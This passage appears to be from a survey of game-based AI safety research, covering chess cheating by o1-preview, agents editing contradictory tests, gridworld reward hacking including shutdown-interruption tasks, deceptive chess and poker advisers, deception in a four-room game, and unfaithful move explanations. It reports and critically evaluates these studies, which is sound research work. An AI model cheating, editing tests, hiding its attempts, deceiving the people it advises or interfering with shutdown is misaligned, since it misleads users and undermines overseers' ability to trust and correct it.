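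Game results reveal only successful cheating. In Palisade's experiment, a test that looked only for impossible wins would have missed about five of every six cheating attempts by o1-preview. Researchers would therefore also need to examine what the model did during the game. They could not rely on asking it afterwards, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating.

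Researchers have applied the idea of an impossible result to programming. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave AI agents 20 small coding tasks. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions, so no correct program could pass all five. In one task, the program had to recognise palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The study counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or if its program passed the contradictory one.

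That criterion is slightly less reliable than a win from a lost position, because a program that forgot to ignore punctuation would also reject the phrase. Requiring the program to pass all five tests would rule out this mistake if another test checks punctuation. The study also recorded whether the agent reported the contradiction, as an honest agent should.

### Visible rewards and hidden objectives

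A model can also get a good score without breaking any rule, if the score does not measure what the designer wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied this by adapting a set of gridworlds from 2017 so that general language models could play them as text. A gridworld is a small map on which an agent moves one square at a time. A program computes both the reward the agent sees and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. The hidden score is therefore an exact answer key, though it depends on the designer's definition of good behaviour.

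In four of the tasks, the two scores can come apart:

- In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track. It earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can also collect reward by stepping back and forth over one tile.
- In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden area. The visible reward includes a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always counts it.
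- In Tomato Watering, the agent can make dry plants look watered, which raises the visible reward but not the hidden score.
- In Safe Interruptibility, a certain tile may shut the agent down, and the hidden score measures whether the agent avoids interfering with this.

| Task | Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
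| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

Scores can be misleading without a record of the moves. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini got stuck moving back and forth between two squares, yet its hidden score was higher than its visible reward. In Safe Interruptibility, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden score by accident, because it misidentified the shutdown tile as an object to collect and moved onto it.

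The results for Absent Supervisor are also weak evidence of deliberate cheating. Every model took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, whereas a model trying to escape punishment should have taken it only when unsupervised. The prompts did not mention the objective, the rewards or the penalty, so the models may not have known that the shortcut was forbidden.

Çağatan and Zhao tested the effect of this missing information in Boat Race by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, which raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.4 without the instruction, and from this they conclude that the prompt is not the main problem. But the one-sentence instruction closed more than half the gap between the two models, so a good deal of the apparent reward hacking probably came from confusion about the task.

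Their training experiments, on smaller Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, make a better case because they show a gap developing between the visible reward and the hidden score. The models were trained to maximise the visible reward. Before training, they did badly on both measures and showed no such gap. In Boat Race, the two larger models ended with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, having learned to step back and forth over one tile. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached about 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden score, so training improved its behaviour by both measures but left a substantial gap.

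Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration. The models found an easy source of reward early, and training reinforced it before they had tried anything better. In Absent Supervisor, a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the same outcome, and giving the model a longer record of its own moves did not help.

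## Misleading advice, bluffing and the weaker judge

Misleading advice can make a chess player lose. The risk is greatest when the adviser is much stronger than the player, who then cannot tell a deep idea from a trap. People who consult an AI system on a subject they don't understand have the same problem, and researchers can use chess to study it on a small scale.

### Helpful and hostile advisers

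In 2020, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues proposed an experiment to study this situation, using two kinds of chess adviser (*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, 2021). One gives advice meant to help the player win, and the other gives advice meant to make the player lose. Both are far stronger than the player and the opponent. At the start of the game, the player gets one of them at random and knows the odds but not which one it is. The odds are set so that a player would do better by always ignoring the advice than by always following it.

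Miller and colleagues suggest training the advisers by self-play, the method that produced the chess program AlphaZero. The player would also be a program at first, because training takes millions of games, but people could replace it later. The main result would be the lowest probability of the adviser being friendly at which the player still uses its advice. A threshold of 40% would be a worse sign for consulting a powerful AI than a threshold of 20%.

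One proposed way to check whether the player uses the advice is to have it choose a move before hearing any, then let it keep that move or switch to a recommended one. Hopeless positions would have to be treated separately, because a player that is about to lose anyway should follow advice from anyone.

A friendly adviser also has to earn trust, and Miller and colleagues use a simple game to show why this can be impossible. A player opens two doors in turn and gets advice before each. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. If the first recommendation leads to the great prize, the player can trust the second, because a hostile adviser would never give that prize away. This changes if another door hides a trap that works only when opened second and does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile adviser would then give up the prize to win the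 player's trust, so good advice on the first door no longer shows that the adviser is friendly. Chess resembles the version with the trap, since one blunder can outweigh twenty good moves.

### Deception Chess

In 2023, members of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a major topic, tried the idea with human advisers. In each game, one honest adviser and two liars discussed the moves with the player in a group chat. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, and a second followed.

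| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Rated roughly 800–900 | New to chess |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, estimated at 1200–1300 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 but probably weaker |
| Advisers | Rated roughly 1500–1600 | Rated roughly 1900 on Chess.com |
| Time used | About 2.5 hours | Just over 2 hours |
| Result | Player won | Player lost |

The first player won but was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. The player had concentrated on judging the moves and did little to test the advisers. Both liars began by recommending good moves to gain trust, and one planned to betray the player later, but the computer's position collapsed first. Near the end, the honest adviser suggested giving up material to reach a simple winning endgame. Everyone found this suspicious, and the player chose something else.

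If the ratings are right, the player was about 400 points weaker than the computer and would have scored about 9% without help, so the win is some evidence that the advice was useful on balance. But the ratings are rough guesses, the computer made several elementary mistakes, and nobody played comparison games without advisers.

In the second game, one liar urged the player to capture a rook, which would leave the player's own queen open to capture. The honest adviser called the move a horrible blunder, but time was short and the player took the rook at once. Afterwards the player was sure that the adviser who had urged the capture was lying, but had not realised that there were two liars.

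The player had also misread chess notation and made at least one unintended move. Readers disagreed about whether this spoiled the experiment. One argued that confusion is part of the real problem, because people who get help from AI will also make basic mistakes, and good advisers should anticipate them. Another replied that most legal chess moves are terrible, so a beginner who misreads the notation would probably lose even if every adviser were honest. Games with three honest advisers would show how much the lying contributed to the loss.

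Another reader suggested playing several games of 20 to 30 minutes instead of one long game. This would have helped with the biggest weakness, a sample of only two games.

### Advice in a solved endgame

The Deception Chess players learned which advice had been bad from an engine. If a game began in an endgame with seven pieces or fewer, a tablebase would prove it. Combined with the rule that the player chooses a move before hearing the advice, it would also measure the effect of each piece of advice:

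effect = ℓ(final move) − ℓ(first choice),

where ℓ is the value loss. In the earlier endgame with White's king on d5 and pawn on e4, only Kd6 wins. A player who first chooses Kd6 and is then talked into Ke5 has lost 1 point through the advice. A player who switches from Ke5 to Kd6 has gained 1.

Solved positions also let researchers measure how well a player judges advice. Suppose a player working alone finds a winning move in 60% of a set of positions. Its adviser is friendly 40% of the time and recommends a winning move; otherwise it recommends a move that gives up the win. The player would score 60% by ignoring the advice and 40% by always following it. Scoring reliably above 60% would show that the player can tell some of the good advice from the bad.

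A tablebase would not reveal subtler harm. Miller and colleagues point out that drawn positions can differ greatly in how easy they are for a person to hold. A hostile adviser could recommend only moves that keep the draw, each with a value loss of zero, while steering the player towards positions where a mistake is likely. Researchers could detect this by comparing the advised players' final results with those of players who received different drawing moves.

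Perfect endgame play can look bizarre to people, so a friendly adviser may do better to recommend a winning move that the player can understand. That move would also be correct according to the tablebase.

### A weaker teacher

Training can involve the same imbalance as advice if people have to grade the work of models that know more than they do. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this by using a weak model to teach a strong one, both general language models from the GPT-4 family. One task was to find the first move of Lichess chess puzzles, whose answers come mostly from engine analysis.

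They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new puzzles, mistakes included. They then trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, and calculated

share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where "ceiling" is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct answers. The calculation is the same as for normalised probe scores, with the teacher as the floor.

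With the smallest teachers, chess students recovered almost none of the gap. Students closer in size to their teachers could recover more than 40% of it. For a given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share, the reverse of the pattern on language tasks. Passing the labels through two models of intermediate size helped, especially for the largest students.

Those models are now old, and a 2026 follow-up got much better results on chess puzzles. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small classifier to predict from the teacher's activations whether each of its answers was correct. They then trained students only on the answers that the classifier trusted most, about 95% of which were correct. These are the students' scores on new puzzles:

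| Student | Teacher's own score | Random sample of teacher's answers | Trusted answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

When the researchers trained a chain of increasingly large Qwen3 models, each teaching the next, the last one reached 48.2%.

Training on the weak teacher's answers worked better than training on correct ones mostly because of the choice of puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the teacher's answers with the official ones, Qwen3-14B still scored 43.6%, compared with 39.9% after training on correct answers to randomly chosen puzzles.

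The official answers were also imperfect. When the classifier trusted a move that the answer key marked wrong, Stockfish often rated that move above the official one. In this comparison, 66.1% of the moves led to a winning mate. An answer key made from solved positions would count every winning move as correct.

The Qwen3 results probably overstate how much chess ability a weak teacher can elicit. Every model scored 0% before training, which suggests that training partly taught them to answer in the required format. The teacher got about 93% of test puzzles wrong, yet training on a random sample of its answers raised Qwen3-14B to 38.1%.

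The percentages in the two papers are also hard to compare. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained student's score of 0%, so OLMo2-13B's recovery with trusted answers is 76%, whereas the earlier formula gives 50%.

The classifier needed correct answers to puzzles from the same collection. People supervising a model on problems that nobody can solve would not have such answers, and would have to hope that a classifier trained on easier problems still worked. Neither experiment included a student trying to mislead its teacher.

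### Why harm is not deception

At move 21 of the first Deception Chess game, the honest adviser supported moving the queen to d5. One of the liars warned that Black could trap the queen there. The liar had invented this danger and privately thought the move was best. Engine analysis later showed that the danger was real and that the warning had saved the player from a mistake that could have lost the game.

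A researcher who labelled advice by its effect on the position would have misclassified both advisers, because the honest one gave harmful advice and the liar gave helpful advice while trying to do harm. A tablebase couldn't fix this, because it records the value of a move but not what the adviser believed or wanted.

Smith and colleagues distinguish three levels of deception to explain what a label has to capture. Passive deception requires no action, as with an insect that looks like a stick. Conditioned deception is a learned or instinctive response, as when a dog whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. Tactical deception is an action chosen for its effect on what someone else believes. They want detectors to catch tactical deception, which includes sandbagging to be deployed.

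Advice can be as harmful as possible without being tactically deceptive. A simple program could look up each position in a tablebase and recommend the legal move that loses the most value. It has no model of the player, so it would give a beginner and a grandmaster the same advice.

*The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) had general language models with up to 20 billion parameters guide an explorer through a maze. The guide could see the whole maze and earned money for each instruction, so it had a reason to prolong the journey. A recommendation counted as deceptive if it was not on a shortest path. A program can compute this exactly, but the label does not distinguish a guide that misreads the map from one that deliberately prolongs the journey to earn more.

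They also looked for the point in the model's written reasoning at which deception became likely. They cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, had the model finish it 50 times, and measured how often the result was deceptive. In the maze, a sudden rise in that rate could mark either the model's decision to deceive the explorer or a mistake in its reasoning. Deception is easier to identify in their card game Bluff, where players announce the rank of cards they place face down, and a claim counts as deceptive if it doesn't match the cards. The model can see its own cards, so a false claim is less likely to be a mistake.

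Instructing a model to be the hostile adviser would also fail to show whether it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from an honesty benchmark in which it played a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility and hiding something from the President. It lied, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing fiction. A chess model told to sabotage a player might also be acting out a role, with no belief about whether a real person would be misled.

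Changing the adviser's situation gives better evidence of whether its bad advice is deliberate. A researcher could tell the adviser that the player will check every recommendation against a tablebase. An adviser that is trying to mislead should become more careful, while one that misunderstands the endgame should keep making the same mistakes. The researcher could also vary the player's strength, since a deceptive adviser would need subtler errors to fool an expert. If the adviser gives bad advice when rewarded for the player's defeat but stops when rewarded for the player's win, incompetence is a poor explanation.

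### Kuhn poker and optimal bluffing

In some games, misleading the opponent is part of perfect play. Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn introduced in 1950, is small enough to show this exactly. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take one hidden card, which only they can see. The first player can bet one more chip or check, which means not betting. After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet can call by matching it or fold and lose the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

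Because the cards are hidden, a position has no single best move in the sense used for chess. The solution is instead a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) lists the equilibrium frequencies:

| Situation | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player, opening | Bet with probability α | Check | Bet with probability 3α |
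| First player, facing a bet after checking | Fold | Call with probability α + 1/3 | Call |
| Second player, after a check | Bet with probability 1/3 | Check | Bet |
| Second player, facing a bet | Fold | Call with probability 1/3 | Call |

The first player can choose any α from 0 to 1/3. With these strategies, the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average.

A bet with the jack is a bluff, because the jack cannot win if the opponent calls. The first player can avoid bluffing by setting α to 0, but must then also stop opening with a bet when holding the king. The second player, however, has to bluff with exactly one jack in three.

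To see where the 1/3 comes from, suppose the first player has checked with a queen and the second player bets. The second player always bets a king and bets a jack with probability b, so the odds of a king to a jack are 1 to b. Folding costs the first player one chip. Calling loses two chips to a king and wins two from a jack, for an average of

(−2 + 2b) / (1 + b).

This equals −1 when b = 1/3. The first player should always fold the queen if the second player bluffs less often than that, and always call if the second player bluffs more often. At 1/3, calling and folding have the same expected value.

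If the second player never bluffs but otherwise follows the table, the first player can safely fold a queen to every bet. The first player's best average result then rises from −1/18 to +1/18 of a chip per hand. Honesty therefore costs the second player 1/9 of a chip per hand and turns a winning position into a losing one.

General language models can bluff too little. In *Skill Issue* (2026), which tested models in several languages, a Gemma model bet with the king at least 92.2% of the time but bluffed at most 2.4% of the time. A player who bets kings that often should bluff with nearly a third of its jacks. An opponent with a queen could fold to every Gemma bet and almost always be right. The low bluffing rate might reflect a reluctance to mislead or just a poor grasp of the game, since the frequencies are consistent with both.

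Researchers can calculate exactly how much a player could lose through such habits. Each player has six situations with two choices, so each has only 2⁶ = 64 ways to play without randomising. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tries all of them to find the best reply to each player's strategy, then adds the payoffs of the two best replies to get exploitability, which is zero at equilibrium.

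Departing from equilibrium isn't always a mistake. Against an opponent who always folds to a bet, betting every hand wins one chip per hand, while the equilibrium strategy in *AlphaExploitem* wins 0.144, averaged over both seats.

Grading individual moves can hide the need to bluff. *PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues) tested general language models on full-scale poker using strategies from solvers, programs that approximate optimal play. It kept only situations where the solver chose one action more than half the time. In Kuhn poker, the same approach would treat a check as the correct move for a second player with a jack, since the equilibrium strategy checks two thirds of the time. Every bluff would count as an error, and a model with a perfect score would be easy to exploit.

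### Vague advice and social games

Optimal advice can also mislead more subtly, by being vague. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a game from economics in which an adviser sees a number ω between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then picks a number. The receiver wants to pick ω, but the adviser wants the receiver to pick ω + b. When b is 0.12, even the most informative equilibrium has only two messages, one for numbers below 0.26 and one for numbers above it.

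The eight general language models tested were much more informative than the equilibrium predicts. At b = 0.12, their messages conveyed on average about 82% of the possible information on the researchers' measure, compared with 18% at equilibrium. This average excludes one model that often broke the required format. The models typically announced ω + b, which is false. A receiver who knows b can subtract it to recover the truth, but one who takes the message literally will be misled. The equilibrium message is true but reveals far less. A test that counted false statements would therefore rate the equilibrium strategy higher, even though the receiver could learn less from it.

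Telling the models to be honest or to maximise their own payoff made little difference. But when told how many intervals to use, the models with stronger reasoning gave a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages. They could often play the vague strategy but did not choose it unprompted.

Other games have no known solution, and their rules for scoring behaviour define what counts as deception. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) had four general language models choose between four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth most to a model alone in its room, and a model that chooses the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. One model knows which room is the death room. Three other language models labelled each message, and a program combined the labels with the facts of the game to sort the informed model's behaviour into one of eight categories.

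Informed models behaved deceptively in 73% of games, with rates ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. This broad definition of deception includes staying silent. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 both scored 100%, but Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another player in 90% of its games, while Grok 4.6 most often withheld what it knew. The prompt also told the models to maximise their score and described the information as secret, which makes silence similar to a poker player's refusal to show a card.

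When the researchers told everyone that one player knew the death room, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 90% to 0%. One would expect tactical deception to be sensitive to other players' beliefs in this way. But the uninformed players also seemed to ask more direct questions, and the models may simply have been answering them.

Casey and colleagues' results also show that harm can occur without deception. In the original version, at least one uninformed player entered the death room in 94% of games. This still happened in 81% of games when the informed model openly named the room, partly because the others often doubted the warning. The informed model also gained little from deception. It got a food room to itself in 91% of games, and this rate varied little between honest and deceptive behaviour.

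## Checking a model's explanations of its moves

An adviser usually gives a reason along with a move, and a weak player may have little else to judge the move by. Language models write fluent reasons whether or not the move is good, so researchers have begun to test the explanations as well as the moves.

### Three separate questions

In a game, a researcher can ask three questions separately:

- Is the move good?
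- Is the explanation true of the position?
- Did the stated reason lead the model to choose the move?

In the earlier endgame, with White's king on d5, White's pawn on e4 and Black's king on f7, only Kd6 wins. Suppose a model plays Ke5 and explains that this puts the king in front of its pawn and keeps Black's king off f6. The tablebase shows that Ke5 gives up the win, and the rules show that both statements in the explanation are true, but neither shows whether the model chose Ke5 for these reasons. To test this, the researcher could delete the explanation from the model's written reasoning and let it choose again. If it still played Ke5, it probably didn't need the stated reasons.

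A model could also play Kd6, a good move, but justify it with the false claim that Black's king is too far away on g8. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes analysed a position correctly and then gave a worse move. In those cases, its explanation was true but did not determine its choice.

### Guessing the move from its explanation

One way to test an explanation is to hide the move and see whether a reader can work it out from the explanation. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) applies this test to general language models on 200 Lichess endgame puzzles. The main results concern GPT-4.1-mini, which is weak at chess. Its moves were legal 51% of the time and matched the puzzle's solution 8% of the time. The solutions again come mostly from engine analysis.

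Parfenova removed the names of moves from each explanation and gave the rest, with the position, to a model that had to guess the move. GPT-4.1-mini's explanations fit the moves it played better than they fit the puzzles' solutions. When it read its own explanations, it recovered the move it had played 38–40% of the time, depending on the style of explanation, and the solution only 6–9% of the time.

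Even so, 40% probably overstates how much the explanations convey, because GPT-4.1-mini might choose the same move again just from seeing the position. Parfenova checked for this on 50 of the puzzles, using two other models as readers. Llama-3.3-70B recovered the played move 4.7% of the time from the board alone, 7.3% with the masked explanation, and 68% when the explanation still named moves. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 0.7%, 2.0% and 73.7%. So the masked explanations helped little beyond the board alone, and the unmasked ones helped mainly because they revealed the move. Llama returned a readable move in only 44% of the trials with masked text, so some of its failures had nothing to do with the explanations.

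In a second test on the same 50 puzzles, Parfenova measured how explanations change the probability Qwen2.5-32B gives to each legal move. With the board alone, the solution was among the model's three most probable moves in about 40% of puzzles. Adding GPT-4.1-mini's masked explanation made no reliable difference. Adding an explanation from a different puzzle lowered that share from 42% to 26% for brief explanations and from 40% to 22% for step-by-step ones.

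Chess vocabulary was also a poor sign of quality. In rook endings, explanations that mentioned a typical idea for that ending made the played move easier to guess (52% against 40% for other explanations), but those moves were right slightly less often (9% against 14%).

These tests show whether an explanation fits a move, but not whether it produced the move. A model could pick a move by habit and then write an explanation that fits it perfectly, so Parfenova treats the guessing test as a proxy.

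### Deleting parts of the reasoning

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the third question directly. It used four-in-a-row, a relative of Connect Four played on a 4×9 board where players can use any empty square. The game appears less often online than chess, so models are less likely to have memorised good moves. The analysis covers 14 general language models whose full written reasoning was available. It examines how the models chose their moves rather than how good the moves were, so it needs only the rules of the game.

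GPT-5 converted each piece of reasoning into a tree of the moves considered in it. The researchers then compared two ways of predicting the final choice from that tree. The first scored the position right after each candidate move and ignored everything deeper. The second scored the final position of each line and worked back by minimax. The first method predicted the choices better for every language model. It alone was right 1,236 times, while minimax alone was right 512 times.

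Next they deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and had each model choose again:

| Text removed | Turns in which the move changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0–2.1% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| The final decision and the longest analysis of another move | 0–1.2% |
| As in the second row, but keeping immediate consequences | 2.5–4.5% |
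| As in the second row, but also keeping deeper look-ahead | 2.1–3.7% |

The written reasoning clearly affects the choice of move, since deleting the analysis of the chosen move had a much larger effect than deleting the analysis of a rival move. Look-ahead beyond the immediate consequences made almost no difference. If one of these models justified a move with a long line of play, that line probably did not determine the choice.

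There are two reasons for caution. Deleting all analysis of a move also deletes most mentions of it, and losing those mentions may have caused some of the changes. A model may also write "this move is strong" after working through a long line. If that sentence counts as a comment on immediate consequences, it stays in the text, and deleting the line changes nothing because the model can still read its conclusion.

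The second row shows that the models still chose the same move in 40–68% of turns after the whole case for it was removed. They may have relied on the remaining notes about threats or favoured the move before writing anything.

### Rewarding moves and rewarding claims

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, which strengthens whatever outputs earn a reward. If only the final move earns a reward, training gives the model no incentive to write accurate reasoning. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect and proposed a remedy, verifiable process supervision, which also rewards claims that a program can check.

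They first trained two general language models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 chess analyses in a fixed format. For each candidate move, the model says whether it captures something or gives check, how likely it is to win, and how play might continue. Because each claim appears in a predictable place, a simple program can extract it. The program checks captures and checks against the rules, and compares most of the rest with Stockfish:

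- **Win chance:** the claim earns full reward if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's figure and nothing if it is more than 10 points away. In between, the reward is 1 − (d − 0.1)/9.9, where d is the difference. A model that claims 70% when the engine's figure is 75% gets about half.
- **Continuation:** the predicted moves earn reward for matching the engine's preferred line, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so that early moves count most.
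- **Internal consistency:** the model's final move should be the candidate to which it gave the highest win chance. This check needs no engine.

During training, the weights shift towards the kinds of claim the model still gets wrong. Claims about check soon needed little weight, and claims about continuations ended with the most.

The table compares the models after learning the format, after further training that rewarded only moves, and after training that rewarded moves and claims. "Correct move" means Stockfish's first choice.

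| Model and training | Correct move | Average win-chance error | Continuation match | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, format only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 32.3% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, moves rewarded | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 18.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, moves and claims rewarded | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 37.6% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, format only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 34.1% | 97.8% |
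| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, moves rewarded | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 33.0% | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, moves and claims rewarded | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 36.2% | 98.5% |

Rewarding moves alone more than doubled move accuracy but harmed the reasoning. Some of the harm was to plain facts about the board, with R1-Distill-Llama's accuracy on captures falling from 46% to 12%. Qwen also began to repeat its analysis of the same move instead of comparing alternatives. Rewarding the claims as well prevented most of this harm without reducing move accuracy.

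Kim and colleagues count a missing win-chance claim as an error of 100 points, so their win-chance errors don't distinguish a model that stops giving win chances from one that gives wildly wrong ones. The improvement from process supervision is also less surprising than it looks, because training rewarded the model on much the same measures the test used.

The consistency score in particular is weak evidence of what caused the move, because a model can earn a perfect score by deciding on a move first and then assigning it the highest win chance.

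Other studies found a more mixed effect. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on chess data and then applied reinforcement learning, with Stockfish supplying most of the answers. If the model had first learned to name the best move immediately, its moves improved but its reasoning often did not match them. If it had first learned to predict whole lines of play, its reasoning mostly continued to match. In both cases it made fewer false statements after reinforcement learning.

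Different rewards may explain why this result seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' finding. One of the four tasks that Dionisopoulos and colleagues rewarded was listing every legal move of a given piece, which directly teaches the model about the board. They also used another language model to check whether the reasoning matched the move, which is less exact than Kim and colleagues' program.

*The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning reduced a chess model's false announcements of checkmate on 100 test positions from 28 to none, and in a second version from 19 to none. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice stayed at 9–10%. Each announcement can be checked against the rules of chess, but the count of false ones would also fall to zero if the model stopped mentioning checkmate.

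The evidence suggests that rewarding only the final move can seriously damage the model's reasoning, and that the effect depends on what the model learned beforehand and what else earns a reward.

### A strong player that explains itself

The models discussed so far were poor or moderate players. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built QUEEN, a much stronger player. It connects a Leela network, trained only on chess, to SmolLM3, a small general language model that reads Leela's activations as it generates text.

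They first trained the connection on questions whose answers follow from the rules, such as which pieces stand on a file. QUEEN correctly answered over 99.9% of questions about where pieces stood and 96% of the hardest kind, which asked about possible moves and attacks after up to eight further moves. It then learned the format of an explanation from GPT-5.6 Sol and went through seven rounds of self-improvement. In each round, QUEEN explained the positions after three candidate moves, another language model merged these into one explanation of the original position, and QUEEN trained on the results that passed a check by Stockfish.

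QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 on the scale Lichess uses for fast games, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. Each model played only 32 games, so the ratings are rough, but the gap to the best general models is large.

| Model | Rating | Puzzle lines without a mistake | Truth of chess ideas, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 68.8% | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 66.9% | 3.30 |
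| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 65.1% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 35.6% | 2.94 |

The second column of results shows how often the line of play in the explanation was free of mistakes, where a mistake is a move that lowers the winning chance by at least 10 percentage points according to Stockfish. QUEEN's lines were slightly better than those of the general models, but nearly a third contained a mistake.

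QUEEN scored lowest of the four in the last column, which covers false statements such as calling a move a fork when it attacks only one piece. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate each explanation from 1 to 5 instead of counting these statements. A 3 means that the explanation is generally right but has serious errors. The judge received Stockfish's best lines, but these don't show whether a move is a fork. It also gave its own explanations the highest score, which may be because they were better or because it is biased toward its own style.

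A program could count many of these errors exactly. For example, Bhaskar and colleagues print an explanation containing the claim that Black's knight on f8 "is still on its starting square". Black's knights start on b8 and g8, so this is false in any game of chess. Finding such claims in free prose is difficult, and Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the format.

QUEEN plays worse than Leela, the network whose activations it reads. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of putting expert knowledge into words, and call it a form of "verbalization debt". The gap is at best an indirect measure of the knowledge QUEEN fails to put into words. Some knowledge may be lost in the connection between the two networks, before any words are involved. QUEEN can also use Leela's activations to choose a strong move without stating what made it strong, which would not lower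 its playing strength. The activations matter a great deal, since an early version without Leela avoided a mistake on the first move of only 9.7% of puzzles, compared with 73.9% with Leela.

Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether QUEEN copies Leela's move and then invents an explanation for it. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela's 54% of the time. This makes copying unlikely, but QUEEN could still choose its own move first and explain it afterwards. Deleting parts of its explanation, as Chen and colleagues did, would be a better test.

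The training data gives some reason to doubt QUEEN's explanations. When the second language model merged three explanations, it was instructed to recommend the move with the best numerical evaluation, even if the written reasoning supported another. QUEEN therefore learned from explanations in which the move was chosen for its evaluation and the reasons were added afterwards.

In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave a general language model, the teacher, Stockfish's solution to each puzzle and told it to write as though it were discovering the answer. A smaller student model was trained on this text and then rewarded for correct moves. It solved 48.1% of test puzzles, while the teacher solved 40.8% without help. The method teaches chess effectively, but the student learns to imitate reasoning that is, by design, a false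 account of how the teacher found the move.

### Descriptions that help another player

Researchers can test an explanation by giving it to a player and seeing whether the player does better. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, had general language models turn Stockfish's plan for a puzzle into a short description. Another player then tried to solve the puzzle with the help of the description. The score was Stockfish's estimate, at the end of the puzzle, of that player's chance of winning.

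A description can work well against the expected reply and fail against any other. Cui and colleagues therefore also tried up to three opponent replies at each turn and followed the one that the player handled worst. They compared descriptions by OpenAI's o3 with descriptions from a chess book, on 30 puzzles where perfect play by the engine's standards would score 0.722:

| Player | Opponent replies tried | No description | From the book | By o3 |
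|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 students | 1 | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
| 30 students | 3 | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |
| o3 | 1 | 0.480 | 0.646 | 0.722 |
| o3 | 3 | 0.387 | 0.588 | 0.619 |

Both kinds of description helped. With o3's descriptions, another copy of o3 got a perfect score when the opponent played the expected moves, but this advantage shrank when the opponent could vary its moves. In that case, the students did slightly better with the book, although the difference was small compared with the variation between students. A language model may therefore be a poor stand-in for human readers.

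In a separate set of 100 puzzles, concrete plans were much more useful than general ideas. With no help, o3 scored 0.62. It scored 0.61 when given a list of themes such as "fork", and 0.81 when given a description of the engine's plan.

Fluent but empty text is hard to score well with on this measure, but the text does not have to be true. "Play Kd6, because Black's king is on g8" would help a player in the earlier endgame even though the reason is false. Removing the names of moves, as Parfenova did, would show how much of the benefit comes from the reasons. The measure also does not show why the writer would choose a move, since o3 was describing Stockfish's plan and not its own.

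### What a tablebase would settle

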